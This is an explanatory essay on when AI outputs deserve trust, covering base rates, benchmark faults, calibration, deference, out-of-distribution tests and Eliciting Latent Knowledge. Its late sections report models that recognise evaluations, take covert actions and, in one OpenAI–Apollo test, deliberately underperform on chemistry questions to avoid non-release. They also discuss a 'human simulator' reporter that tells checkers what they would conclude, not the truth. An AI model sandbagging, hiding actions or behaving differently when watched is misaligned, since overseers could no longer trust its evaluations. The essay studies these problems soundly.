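Before the model answers, the odds that the molecule is effective are 1 to 999. The answer multiplies them by 0.99/0.01 = 99, which gives 99 to 999, or about 9%. If half the molecules had been effective, the same answer would have given odds of 99 to 1, or 99%.

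A track record sometimes already reflects the base rate, so this correction shouldn't be applied to every improbable claim. If the scored molecules came from the same supply as the new one, the person can look up how often the predictor's "yes" answers were right. Out of 1,000 such molecules, it would have said "yes" to about 11 and been right about only one of them, even though its overall accuracy was 99%. If instead 99% of its "yes" answers had been right, she should be about 99% confident in the next one. Lowering her confidence because effective molecules are rare would count their rarity twice.

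She does need the correction when the tester chose a different mix, such as half effective molecules and half ineffective ones. Testers have good reason to do this, since a random sample of 1,000 molecules might contain no effective ones. But the share of "yes" answers that were right in the test doesn't apply to ordinary use. She has to combine the accuracy on each group in the test with the base rate in ordinary use.

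A low base rate need not undermine an answer to an open question. Suppose a newspaper misprints one winning lottery number in a hundred. The number it prints today had perhaps one chance in ten million of winning, yet a reader can be 99% confident that it won, because a misprint could have produced any of millions of other numbers and was very unlikely to produce this one. The same holds for a predictor that names one molecule out of 10,000 candidates, provided that its errors are spread over the candidates. If it tends to name whichever molecule its user already favours, an answer that agrees with the user deserves less confidence than the predictor's overall accuracy suggests.

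### Faults in the record itself

All of this assumes that the score is correct. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described serious faults in one of the most widely used tests of programming ability. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real open-source software. A model receives a description of a bug and writes a fix, which counts as correct if the repaired program passes tests that the model can't see. OpenAI had created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove faulty ones.

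The audit covered 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found material faults in 59.4%, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. In one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

OpenAI audited the problems most likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole set. It amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that failed these and solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Reading that score as a 19% failure rate at programming would have been too pessimistic.

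The audit also found evidence that models had seen some of the tasks in training, which can inflate their scores. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem description omitted. It had apparently learned of the parameter from the software's release notes.

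If the predictor had seen 900 of its 1,000 questions in training and remembered the answers, its 990 right answers would include only 90 out of 100 on questions that were new to it. Errors in the answer key can also make a score misleading. If the key is wrong on 10 questions, a predictor that is always right would score 990. A predictor that learned from the same mistaken textbook as the people who wrote the key could also score 990, but 10 of those answers would be errors marked as correct, so only 980 would be true. All three predictors get the same score, so the score alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

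OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another set, SWE-Bench Pro. It then audited that set too and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. These audits were possible because engineers could read the problems and judge the solutions. On more difficult questions, where few people can judge the answers, mistakes in the answer key would be harder to find.

### Does the model know when it is wrong?

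A language model can output a confidence level with each answer, which might help someone tell the 990 right answers from the 10 wrong ones. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers often measure calibration by the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence.

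*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models released by mid-2025. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. The gap depended strongly on difficulty. In one test, the models were given a person's sex and an age the person had already reached. They guessed the age at which the person would die and estimated the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years of the truth. Michael and colleagues calculated the real probability from American life tables. For a margin of one year, the models' estimates averaged 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, their estimates averaged 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%.

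People make the same kind of error, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It makes stated confidence least useful on the questions where people most need it. Sánchez's results suggest that newer models make this error too. On simple questions about charts, GPT-5.6 Sol stated 97.9% confidence on average and was right 97.1% of the time. On the questions about the financial documents, it was right 82.9% of the time, and 78.9% when the folder also held irrelevant documents. But Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

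Some models state much more accurate probabilities than others. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some that a model had no way of answering, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. It used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model that guesses among four options and always says 25% would score 0.1875. The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored about 0.103, while five of the 15 did worse than guessing and saying 25%.

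The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, though. A model that is right half the time and always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives a better example of good calibration without high accuracy. On a test of filling gaps in proofs, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average calibration error of only 0.13, among the best of the models tested, although it was right just 41% of the time. Some other models' confidence was usually off by 70 to 90 percentage points.

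Training seems to cause part of models' overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open-weight models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The training improved their accuracy but raised their calibration error by about 13 percentage points. The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the identical answer appeared in the user's message. The difference averaged between 16 and 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked. A user can therefore get a less confident estimate by pasting a model's answer into a new message as if it were her own and asking how likely it is to be right.

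*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models' internal activity contained well-calibrated information about accuracy, but their stated confidence hardly followed it.

Miscalibrated confidence can still be informative. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list unsolved geometry problems that it had at least an even chance of solving, and to estimate its chance for each. After they removed problems that were badly stated or already solved, 87 remained. The model's estimates implied that it would solve about 54 of these, but it solved 9.

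| Stated chance of solving the problem | Problems | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

These are forecasts of whether the model would find a solution, not its confidence in an answer it has already given. But the table shows how to use any stated confidence that has its own track record. Someone who knows these results and sees the model claim an 82% chance of success should estimate the chance at roughly 37%, and only tentatively, since that row contains only eight problems. She can still infer that the model is more likely to solve this problem than one it rated at 55%. She can correct the model's stated confidence in this way only for kinds of questions whose answers people eventually learned.

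### Deferring to the answer or weighing it

A person often has evidence of her own, which may conflict with the model's answer. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that when someone recognises an epistemic authority, the authority's belief should replace her own reasons instead of being added to them. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Benjamin Lange considers the same view about machines and calls it "AI Preemptionism".

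The main argument for deferring to a model is based on track records. Suppose the model is right on 990 questions out of 1,000 and a doctor on 800, that the questions are yes-or-no, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 206 questions, and the model will be right on 198 of those. If the doctor always follows the model, she will be right 990 times. If she keeps her own answer in a random half of the disagreements, she will lose 99 right answers and gain 4, leaving her with 895, almost a tenth fewer.

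But the doctor can count her own opinion as evidence and still side with the model every time they disagree. The model's answer favours one side by 99 to 1, and her opinion favours the other by 4 to 1. If the odds start even, the two together make them 99 to 4, so she should be about 96% confident that the model is right. This agrees with the count above, since 198 is 96% of 206. She loses no accuracy, because she still accepts the model's answer in all these disagreements, but she believes it less firmly. A view that gave her own reasons no weight would leave her 99% confident even when she and the model disagree, and over many such questions she would be overconfident.

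Whether her evidence should count depends on whether the model has already used it. Suppose she holds a laboratory result that favours the opposite answer by 9 to 1. If the model never saw the result and its errors have nothing to do with what the result shows, the odds become 99 to 9, and she should be 92% confident in the model's answer. If the model had the result and took proper account of it, its 99% accuracy already reflects that evidence, and she should stay at 99%. Subtracting it again would be double counting. (This assumes that the model is still right 99% of the time when such a result points against its answer. If it is less accurate in those cases, she should use the lower figure.)

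Lange thinks that people will too readily assume the second case. A model that usually does better than its users seems to have considered everything, and because it is opaque, they can't easily find out what it missed. It also gives few of the signs of trouble, such as hesitation, that they would notice in a human expert. He therefore defends a "total evidence" view, on which a model's output contributes to a person's reasons without replacing them. On his version, she should withhold or reconsider her deference if any of four conditions holds:

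- The claim lies outside the domain in which people have validated the model.
- There is evidence that the model is biased or makes recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees with it.
- She has independent reasons that the model plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, she should defer.

A preemptionist could accept the first two conditions, because a model that meets either of them may not be an authority on the question at all. The third follows from the arithmetic. If two independent predictors with 99% accuracy give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, the evidence is balanced at 99 to 99, and her odds are the same as before she heard either answer. The disagreement is about the fourth, where Lange's view seems right as an account of rational belief, because we cannot infer from the model's record that evidence it never had is worthless.

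His rule is cruder than the arithmetic. Under the rule, she should withhold deference or think again when the contrary evidence is 9 to 1, but by the calculation she should still be 92% confident in the answer. She should believe the opposite only if the contrary evidence is stronger than 99 to 1. The broken leg in the cinema forecast example is that strong, but most exceptions people think they have found are not.

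To apply the fourth condition, she must also know something about the model, at least what information it received. This is often easy to find out. For example, a network that analyzes X-rays isn't given what the patient said about her travels. It is far harder to tell which considerations went into an answer from a language model trained on much of the internet, and the right confidence may be anywhere between 92% and 99%.

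### How people do when they work with AI

The arithmetic assumes someone who weighs evidence perfectly, and real people may do better to follow a simpler rule. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so most involved weaker systems than today's.

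Results varied around this average depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. According to MIT Sloan, where two of the three researchers worked, combinations were more promising on tasks where people outperformed the AI. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, reports that where people alone did worse than the AI, giving them the final decision made the results worse than the AI's own. One would expect this if people who know less than the AI can't tell which of its answers to overrule. The finding gives some support to preemption as practical advice, since a person who knows that the model has the better record on this kind of question, and that people like her usually overrule it wrongly, has a reason to distrust her own weighing of the evidence.

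People working with a model can still do better than people working alone. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students in which those who could use a language model identified the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the rest. In one of the cases, 85.3% of the students with the model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did. These figures don't show whether the assisted students would have done even better by copying the model's first suggestion every time.

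Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that people must know the right answers before they can establish that a human-AI team beats both of its members. At the time of a decision, a team's past success is one more track record. It shows how well this kind of person does when consulting this model in this way, and a patient deciding whether to believe a doctor assisted by AI should want that record more than the model's own.

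Deferring to a model can also be dangerous. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

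The record the radiologists had seen supports some deference to the suggestions. After ten right suggestions out of ten, a uniform prior gives odds of 11 to 1 that the next is right. If a radiologist who is right four times out of five disagrees with that suggestion, she should still favour it by 11 to 4, or 73%. This is only a rough figure, because it treats the choice as one between two ratings and real ratings have more categories. But the ten cases weren't representative, because the researchers had arranged for the suggestions to be correct. The later error rate was 30%, higher than even the cautious upper bound of about 26% that ten correct suggestions would imply. The radiologists were wrong mainly if they treated ten successes like a thousand, or stayed as confident after seeing suggestions that were plainly mistaken.

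Clinicians also let harmful advice through in ordinary practice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used a language model in 2024. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of these recommendations, more than half, appeared in the final documentation. The risks in clinicians' original notes were completely removed in 118 encounters, so consulting the model did more good than harm on a simple count that ignores how serious each risk was.

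The evidence that explanations help people reject wrong answers is poor. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce people's tendency to accept wrong recommendations and occasionally increase trust in those recommendations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that earlier work on doctors and language models had mostly neglected the effect of the explanations.

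A persuasive explanation may be only weak evidence that an answer is right, because a model can also write persuasive explanations for wrong answers. Suppose that a persuasive explanation accompanies 95% of a model's right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. A user who finds the explanation persuasive should then multiply her odds that the answer is right by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If she was 80% confident before, her odds rise from 4 to 1 to about 4.2 to 1, or 81%. If she feels much surer than that, she is responding to how well the model writes. To do better, she would have to check something in the explanation that is less likely to hold up when the answer is wrong.

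## Whether a track record extends to claims no one can check

People can score an answer only if they can find out whether it is true. The predictor's record of 1,000 questions therefore includes no uncheckable answers, and a longer record wouldn't include any either.

A track record extends to a claim no one can check only if whatever prevents the check has little to do with the predictor's accuracy. Suppose a teacher loses the page of the answer key that covers ten of the questions. Losing the page didn't make those questions harder, so she can still be about 99% confident in each of the predictor's answers to them. But if no one can check an answer because the problem is too hard for any human, it may also be too hard for the predictor, and its difficulty may have kept such problems out of the predictor's training.

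### Goldman's eclipse

Goldman's *Experts* (2001) argues that novices can assess a human expert's track record even though they can't judge claims in the expert's field from their current position. Whether a person can check a claim depends on her position, and positions change. In 2000, ordinary people couldn't tell whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will be able to tell. If someone repeatedly makes such claims and they repeatedly come true, novices can infer that she has a special way of knowing, even if they have no idea what it is. Luck is often an unlikely explanation, because many of these questions have a huge number of possible answers. A doctor asked for a cure, for example, has to pick one medicine out of tens of thousands.

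This argument works best for claims that people can't check yet, such as a forecast of tomorrow's wind. It also covers many claims that a person lacks the competence to check, since someone who can't diagnose an engine fault can still see whether the repaired car runs. When a check is too dangerous to run now, the argument applies only if somebody eventually runs it, perhaps by launching the spaceship without a crew. It doesn't cover claims that no observation would ever settle, such as the claim that one of two descriptions of gravity is the true one when both predict the same observations.

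Even to trust a forecast of tomorrow's wind, the novice has to assume that unchecked claims resemble those that people have checked. This assumption is easy to defend for eclipses, because astronomers use the same laws of motion to predict an eclipse in 2130 as one next year. Users of an oracle don't know whether it likewise uses the same method for checked and unchecked claims.

Goldman also thinks novices can extend their trust from proven experts to the people those experts have trained, who have presumably acquired similar information and methods. The nearest equivalent for models would be to extend trust from one model to another trained by the same procedure, but this turns out to be risky.

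### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that all have close to the minimum average error on test cases from the same source as the training data. Duede's worry about networks with equal scores is about underspecification. A larger test from the same source measures each predictor's average error more precisely, but it doesn't help anyone choose among them.

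D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with a more familiar failure. In one study, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink helped to predict the diagnoses in the data, so the predictor with the best score had to use it, and retraining would have produced the same fault. When a procedure is underspecified, nothing in the data favours the bad predictor over the good one, and which one training produces can depend on the random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes the network's starting values. D'Amour and colleagues found this in systems for images, medical scans, language and health records. Versions that did equally well on ordinary tests performed differently on "stress tests" of particular behaviours, such as how well a model handles images from a different instrument.

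People can use this idea even when they don't know the right answer. An engineer could train ten versions of the predictor that differ only in their seed but have equally good records, and give each one the unverifiable question. If six output "yes" and four output "no", their records give her almost no reason to believe either answer. If all ten output "yes", she can rule out this problem, but they might agree only because they all rely on the same misleading cue, such as surgical ink.

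Sometimes the training data can't settle how a model will behave in use. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, discuss an oracle trained on historical data, which its predictions couldn't have affected because nobody saw them. Once many people trust the oracle, a prediction that share prices will rise leads them to buy, and prices rise. An oracle that ignores the effects of its own predictions would have the same record on the historical data as one that picks self-fulfilling predictions. One remedy is to hide a random few of the oracle's predictions until the outcome is known and train it only on those, but this works only for questions whose outcome people eventually learn.

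### Storms stronger than any in training

Researchers can simulate an unverifiable claim by leaving one kind of case out of a model's training and then testing the model on it. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather. They trained 25 versions, five on each of five datasets. One dataset contained all the weather from 1979 to 2015. Stronger storms have lower air pressure, so another dataset left out every sample in which pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all storms of Category 3 to 5. A control dataset left out the same number of samples at random but kept the strong storms. The researchers then tested the versions on the 20 Category 5 storms of 2018 to 2023, in which the pressure fell below 970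 hectopascals.

The versions trained on all the data or on the control set forecast these storms fairly well, though they tended to underestimate the storms' strength. The versions that had never seen a strong storm predicted pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in their training, they predicted that it would weaken. Their output gave no warning of this. They were about as accurate as the others on ordinary weather and weaker storms, so someone who knew only that record would have had no reason to expect the failure.

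The last two training sets each left out strong storms from only one ocean region, the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. Versions trained on these sets did much better on the strongest storms of the missing region. For 3 of the 13 storms in the Western Pacific, they did about as well as the versions trained on the full data. Strong storms outside the tropics, which can have equally low pressure, hadn't helped as much. Sun and colleagues think this is because a different physical process drives those storms.

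Dubai's record rainfall of April 2024 fits the same pattern. An average of 60 millimetres fell in 12 hours over an area 100 kilometres square. The most that had fallen there in the training data of three AI models was 33. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, report that two of the models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. The third, FuXi, predicted less than 33. The training data included similar weather systems elsewhere that had produced as much rain or more, and the researchers credit the two models' success to learning from those systems. They found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker rain in Dubai. Their evidence is less direct than that from the cyclone experiment, because they didn't train new models from scratch without the distant events.

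It seems that a model's track record can extend to a case that looks new if the model has learned from cases that work the same way. To judge whether it has, a person needs to know something about both the subject and the training data.

Newer weather models count against any general claim that AI fails beyond the familiar range. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI systems with a leading physics-based system, all of which produce many possible forecasts, on how well they predicted that local records would be broken in 2022, and by how much. For heat and cold, the AI systems did better at almost every lead time and margin. For wind, their advantage shrank as the margin grew. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found the same advantage for record heat in every region examined.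 *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI model called FGN predicted the positions of about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025 better than the physics-based system, but still underestimated their strongest winds.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also argue that some earlier tests were unfair. Suppose tomorrow's highest temperature is equally likely to be 38 or 44 degrees. A model trained to minimise squared error should predict 41. A tester who looks only at the days that reached 44 will find the forecasts 3 degrees too low, even though no better single number was available. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) reports that the ranking of models depends strongly on such choices about how to test them. The physics-based model usually looks better when testers consider only cases where an extreme event happened, and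 AI models look better when false alarms are considered worse than misses.

This criticism can't account for the result of the cyclone experiment, because the versions trained on strong storms did much better on the same 20 storms than the versions that weren't. A temperature that is unprecedented in one town may be common in another, so it may already be in the training data of a model that learned from the whole world's weather. The newer results give good reason to extend a model's track record past a local boundary, but they provide little evidence about how it handles processes absent from its training data.

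### Molecules in pockets where they shouldn't fit

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, changed the questions instead of the training data. They studied models such as AlphaFold3, which predict the shape of a protein together with a small molecule attached to it, called a ligand. On one standard test, AlphaFold3 places about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms of their measured position. (An ångström is about the size of an atom.)

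Masters and colleagues altered the protein pocket where the ligand sits. In one version they replaced all the amino acids around the ligand with glycine, the smallest, which removes most of the contacts that hold the ligand in place. In another they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket. For the molecule ATP and the protein CDK2, all four models they tested still predicted that ATP would bind the same way after the change to glycine. After the change to phenylalanine, two models still placed ATP entirely inside the filled pocket. Several of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

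The researchers then made such changes to 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold3 on them. Among the complexes with a confidence score above 80, the model put the ligand in its original position in 78% of the unaltered ones, and still did so in 42% to 52% after the changes, depending on their type.

Nobody measured where the ligands go in the altered proteins. Masters and colleagues infer from chemistry that the ligands should leave the pocket, and they judge AlphaFold3's predictions by that inference. The inference is strong, but a few of the altered proteins may still hold their ligands where AlphaFold3 put them.

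The evidence is divided on whether models are less accurate on measured complexes that differ more from their training data. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 2,600 complexes published after the models' training data ended. All four were less accurate the less a complex resembled anything in the training data. But *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) found no such trend in 489 new ligands of Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold3 and another model, Chai-1, each placed about 70% of the ligands correctly, compared with 40% for a conventional program.

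The two results may conflict only because the researchers measured similarity differently. Škrinjar and colleagues compared the shape of the pocket and how the ligand sits in it. Kim and colleagues compared the chemical structures of the ligands, all of which bind to the same pocket, and up to 326 of their team's earlier molecules for that pocket were public before the models' training cutoff. A molecule with unfamiliar chemistry may therefore still have been a familiar kind of case. AlphaFold3 did badly at predicting changes in the protein's own shape. It predicted one such change in 4 of 19 cases and another in none of 20, although it often placed the ligand correctly anyway. A chemist who wants to apply the 70% figure to a new molecule has to decide, without help from the score, which kind of similarity matters.

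### Learning from easy questions and weak teachers

With language models, the unfamiliar cases are often just harder ones. If people can check only easy answers, they may have to train a model on easy questions and hope that it also gets the hard ones right. Studies disagree about how well this works. Hase and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty on a finer scale and reached a less hopeful conclusion.

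They estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the graded answers of thousands of language models. In the method they used, which comes from educational testing, the probability that a model of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty β is

1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)).

If a model's ability θ is 2 more than a question's difficulty β, the probability that it answers correctly is 88%, and if they are equal, it is 50%. Kordi and colleagues divided each dataset into ten groups by difficulty, trained seven models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most with questions of neighbouring difficulty. It helped less as the gap in difficulty widened, and sometimes the models did worse than they had without it.

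People were also poor judges of what the models would find hard, since school grade, question length and similar signs of difficulty mostly had little to do with difficulty for the models. The strongest correlation was 0.56, for answer length in one set of mathematics problems, but in some other sets longer answers went with slightly easier questions. So someone who thinks an unverifiable question is only a little harder than the scored ones may be badly wrong about how hard it is for the model. They also can't estimate β for that question, because doing so requires graded answers.

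Another line of research asks what happens when the teacher makes mistakes. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in which a small model plays the part of human supervisors and a larger one plays the part of a future model that knows more than they do. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the procedure. Researchers train the small model on correct answers, train the large model on the small model's answers, and finally train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done. The result is the "performance gap recovered":

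PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher).

If the weak teacher scores 60%, the student 81% and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the PGR is 21/30, or 0.7. Burns and colleagues found that students usually did better than their teachers. With an extra training technique, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks after learning from a GPT-2-level teacher. This is encouraging because the student correctly answered many questions that its teacher had got wrong.

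*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that when the weak teacher labeled unfamiliar, corrupted images, the student did worse than the teacher for 11 of 19 kinds of corruption, which makes the PGR negative. In all these experiments, researchers could measure how well the student did only because they had the correct answers. Burns and colleagues also pointed out that future models might imitate human errors more easily than the students in their experiments imitated a small model's errors. If a model did learn to imitate human errors, the people who made those errors would judge its answers to be correct.

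### The two reporters

ARC's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem in its purest form, using the diamond in the vault. The owner adds a part called the "reporter" to her camera-predicting model and trains it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases in which people know the answer. The training might produce either of two reporters:

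- The *direct translator* says what is true, as far as the model can tell.
- The *human simulator* says what a human checker would conclude from the evidence available to her.

The translator and the simulator give the same answer wherever the checker is right. But if a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera and the model represents this, the translator's answer is that the diamond is gone, and the simulator's is that it is still there.

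Bayes' rule shows why no amount of ordinary testing can separate them. Let T be the hypothesis that the reporter is a translator and S the hypothesis that it is a simulator. Then

P(T | scores)/P(S | scores) = P(T)/P(S) × P(scores | T)/P(scores | S).

If T and S predict the same scores, the last factor is 1, so the tests don't change the odds, no matter how many are run.

The tests still achieve something, because they rule out reporters that are simply unreliable. Suppose the owner starts with a probability of 10% for T, 10% for S and 80% for an unreliable reporter of some kind. A long and excellent record reduces the 80% almost to zero and leaves T and S at about 50% each. But however long the record grows, T can't rise above 50%. If a translator would be right 99% of the time about questions that deceive people, and a simulator half the time, she should be 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 74.5%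 confident in an answer to such a question. (This is the formula La + (1 − L)b again, with the probability of T in place of L.)

This reasoning still allows people to learn from experience. Some contrived rival fits any record equally well, but people can reasonably give contrived rivals a tiny starting probability. The human simulator isn't contrived. The owner grades the reporter by what checkers conclude, so training rewards a simulator at least as much as a translator.

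Scoring against the checkers' answer key may even reward the simulator more. A perfect simulator gets full marks because it repeats every mistake in the key, while a perfect translator loses marks wherever it correctly disagrees with the key. The two can give different answers only on questions the checkers got wrong, so telling which is which requires someone to discover those mistakes later.

As in Goldman's eclipse example, a claim that can't be checked now may be confirmed later. Suppose a model makes a claim that all the experts reject, and years later it turns out to be right. A translator that is right 99% of the time would probably have made the claim, whereas an imperfect simulator of those experts might have done so only 5% of the time. Each such case multiplies the odds in favour of T by 0.99/0.05, or about 20, so two of them would turn even odds into about 390 to 1. A few such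 cases can therefore be stronger evidence for T than a million routine successes. But the owner must also count the times when the model contradicted the experts and was wrong.

This doesn't rule out that the reporter simulates better-informed people and says what humanity will eventually conclude, since such a simulator would also have been right about every surprise that people later confirmed. It deserves a lower starting probability because the owner trained the reporter on the judgments of present checkers, not future ones. But claims that people will never settle, or will always get wrong, can't provide evidence against such a simulator. That evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as a probe that reads the model's internal activity or a debate in which a second model attacks the claim.

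### Models that recognise tests

The two reporters are hypothetical, but real language models can often detect when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models transcripts from tests and ordinary use. The best model distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for chance.

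In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published evidence that recognising a test affects how a model behaves. After they trained OpenAI's model o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user, the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers edited the reasoning to strengthen that idea, and more common when they removed the idea. They therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests. Anthropic reported a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same month. Some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent when researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested.

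These experiments mostly measured conduct, not accuracy. They don't show that a model that answers 99% of chemistry questions correctly in an exam will answer fewer correctly for a chemist at work. That would require the model to answer differently when it isn't being tested, and there is little evidence that models do this on ordinary factual questions. But OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model's answers can depend on what it expects to result from them. In one test, o3 read a document suggesting that models that did too well in chemistry would not be released, and it deliberately answered some of the questions wrongly, so its score understated what it could do.

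The experiments do show that models can draw the distinction behind the hypothesis "accurate when tested, different otherwise". This matters more for unverifiable claims than for others. Testers can try to make a test look like ordinary use, which makes the score better evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. It is harder to disguise a checkable question as an uncheckable one, because the wording often shows whether anybody could know the answer. A model can therefore treat the two kinds of question differently without recognising that it is being tested.

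### Letting a model grade itself

Asking the model, or another one like it, whether its unverifiable answers are right doesn't solve this problem, at least in its simplest form. Jonathan Vogel's *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000) describes a similar case, in which a driver called Roxanne believes her petrol gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. Whenever it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and, because she has also noted the reading, that the gauge is right on this occasion. After doing this many times, she infers that the gauge is reliable, although she has never looked in the tank. Vogel calls this "bootstrapping", and nearly everyone agrees that it can't give her a good reason to trust the gauge.

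Vogel used the case against reliabilism. If the gauge is reliable, Goldman's early theory seems to imply that each of Roxanne's beliefs about the tank is justified, and it isn't obvious where her reasoning goes wrong. Stewart Cohen, in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002), argued that the problem affects any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know that the source is reliable.

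Bayes' rule explains why the exercise is useless, whether or not reliabilism is true. Roxanne would have found the gauge right every time whether it was accurate or stuck, so her findings favour neither possibility. Similarly, if a predictor approves its own answers whenever it is asked, its approval of a thousand unverifiable answers is no evidence that any of them is right.

Self-grading is more useful for finding errors than for confirming answers. If a model gives a 70% probability that a drug works and, in another conversation, a 50% probability that it doesn't, at least one of the figures is wrong, and people can tell this without testing the drug. Some models may also be better at spotting mistakes than at avoiding them. In that case, a model's approval of its own answer is some evidence that the answer is right, and people can measure how strong that evidence is by comparing how often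 the model approves right and wrong answers. But they can do this only with answers they can check, so applying the result to an unverifiable claim means assuming that the model's grading is as reliable there.

Grading by a second model seems better than self-grading, since the second model might not share the first one's mistakes. But Goldman argues that the number of human experts who agree is informative only to the extent that they reached their opinions independently. Experts in the same field often haven't, because the same person has influenced them. Goldman therefore thinks a small group of more independent experts can outweigh a larger group. Language models have learned from much of the same text, so they probably share many errors.

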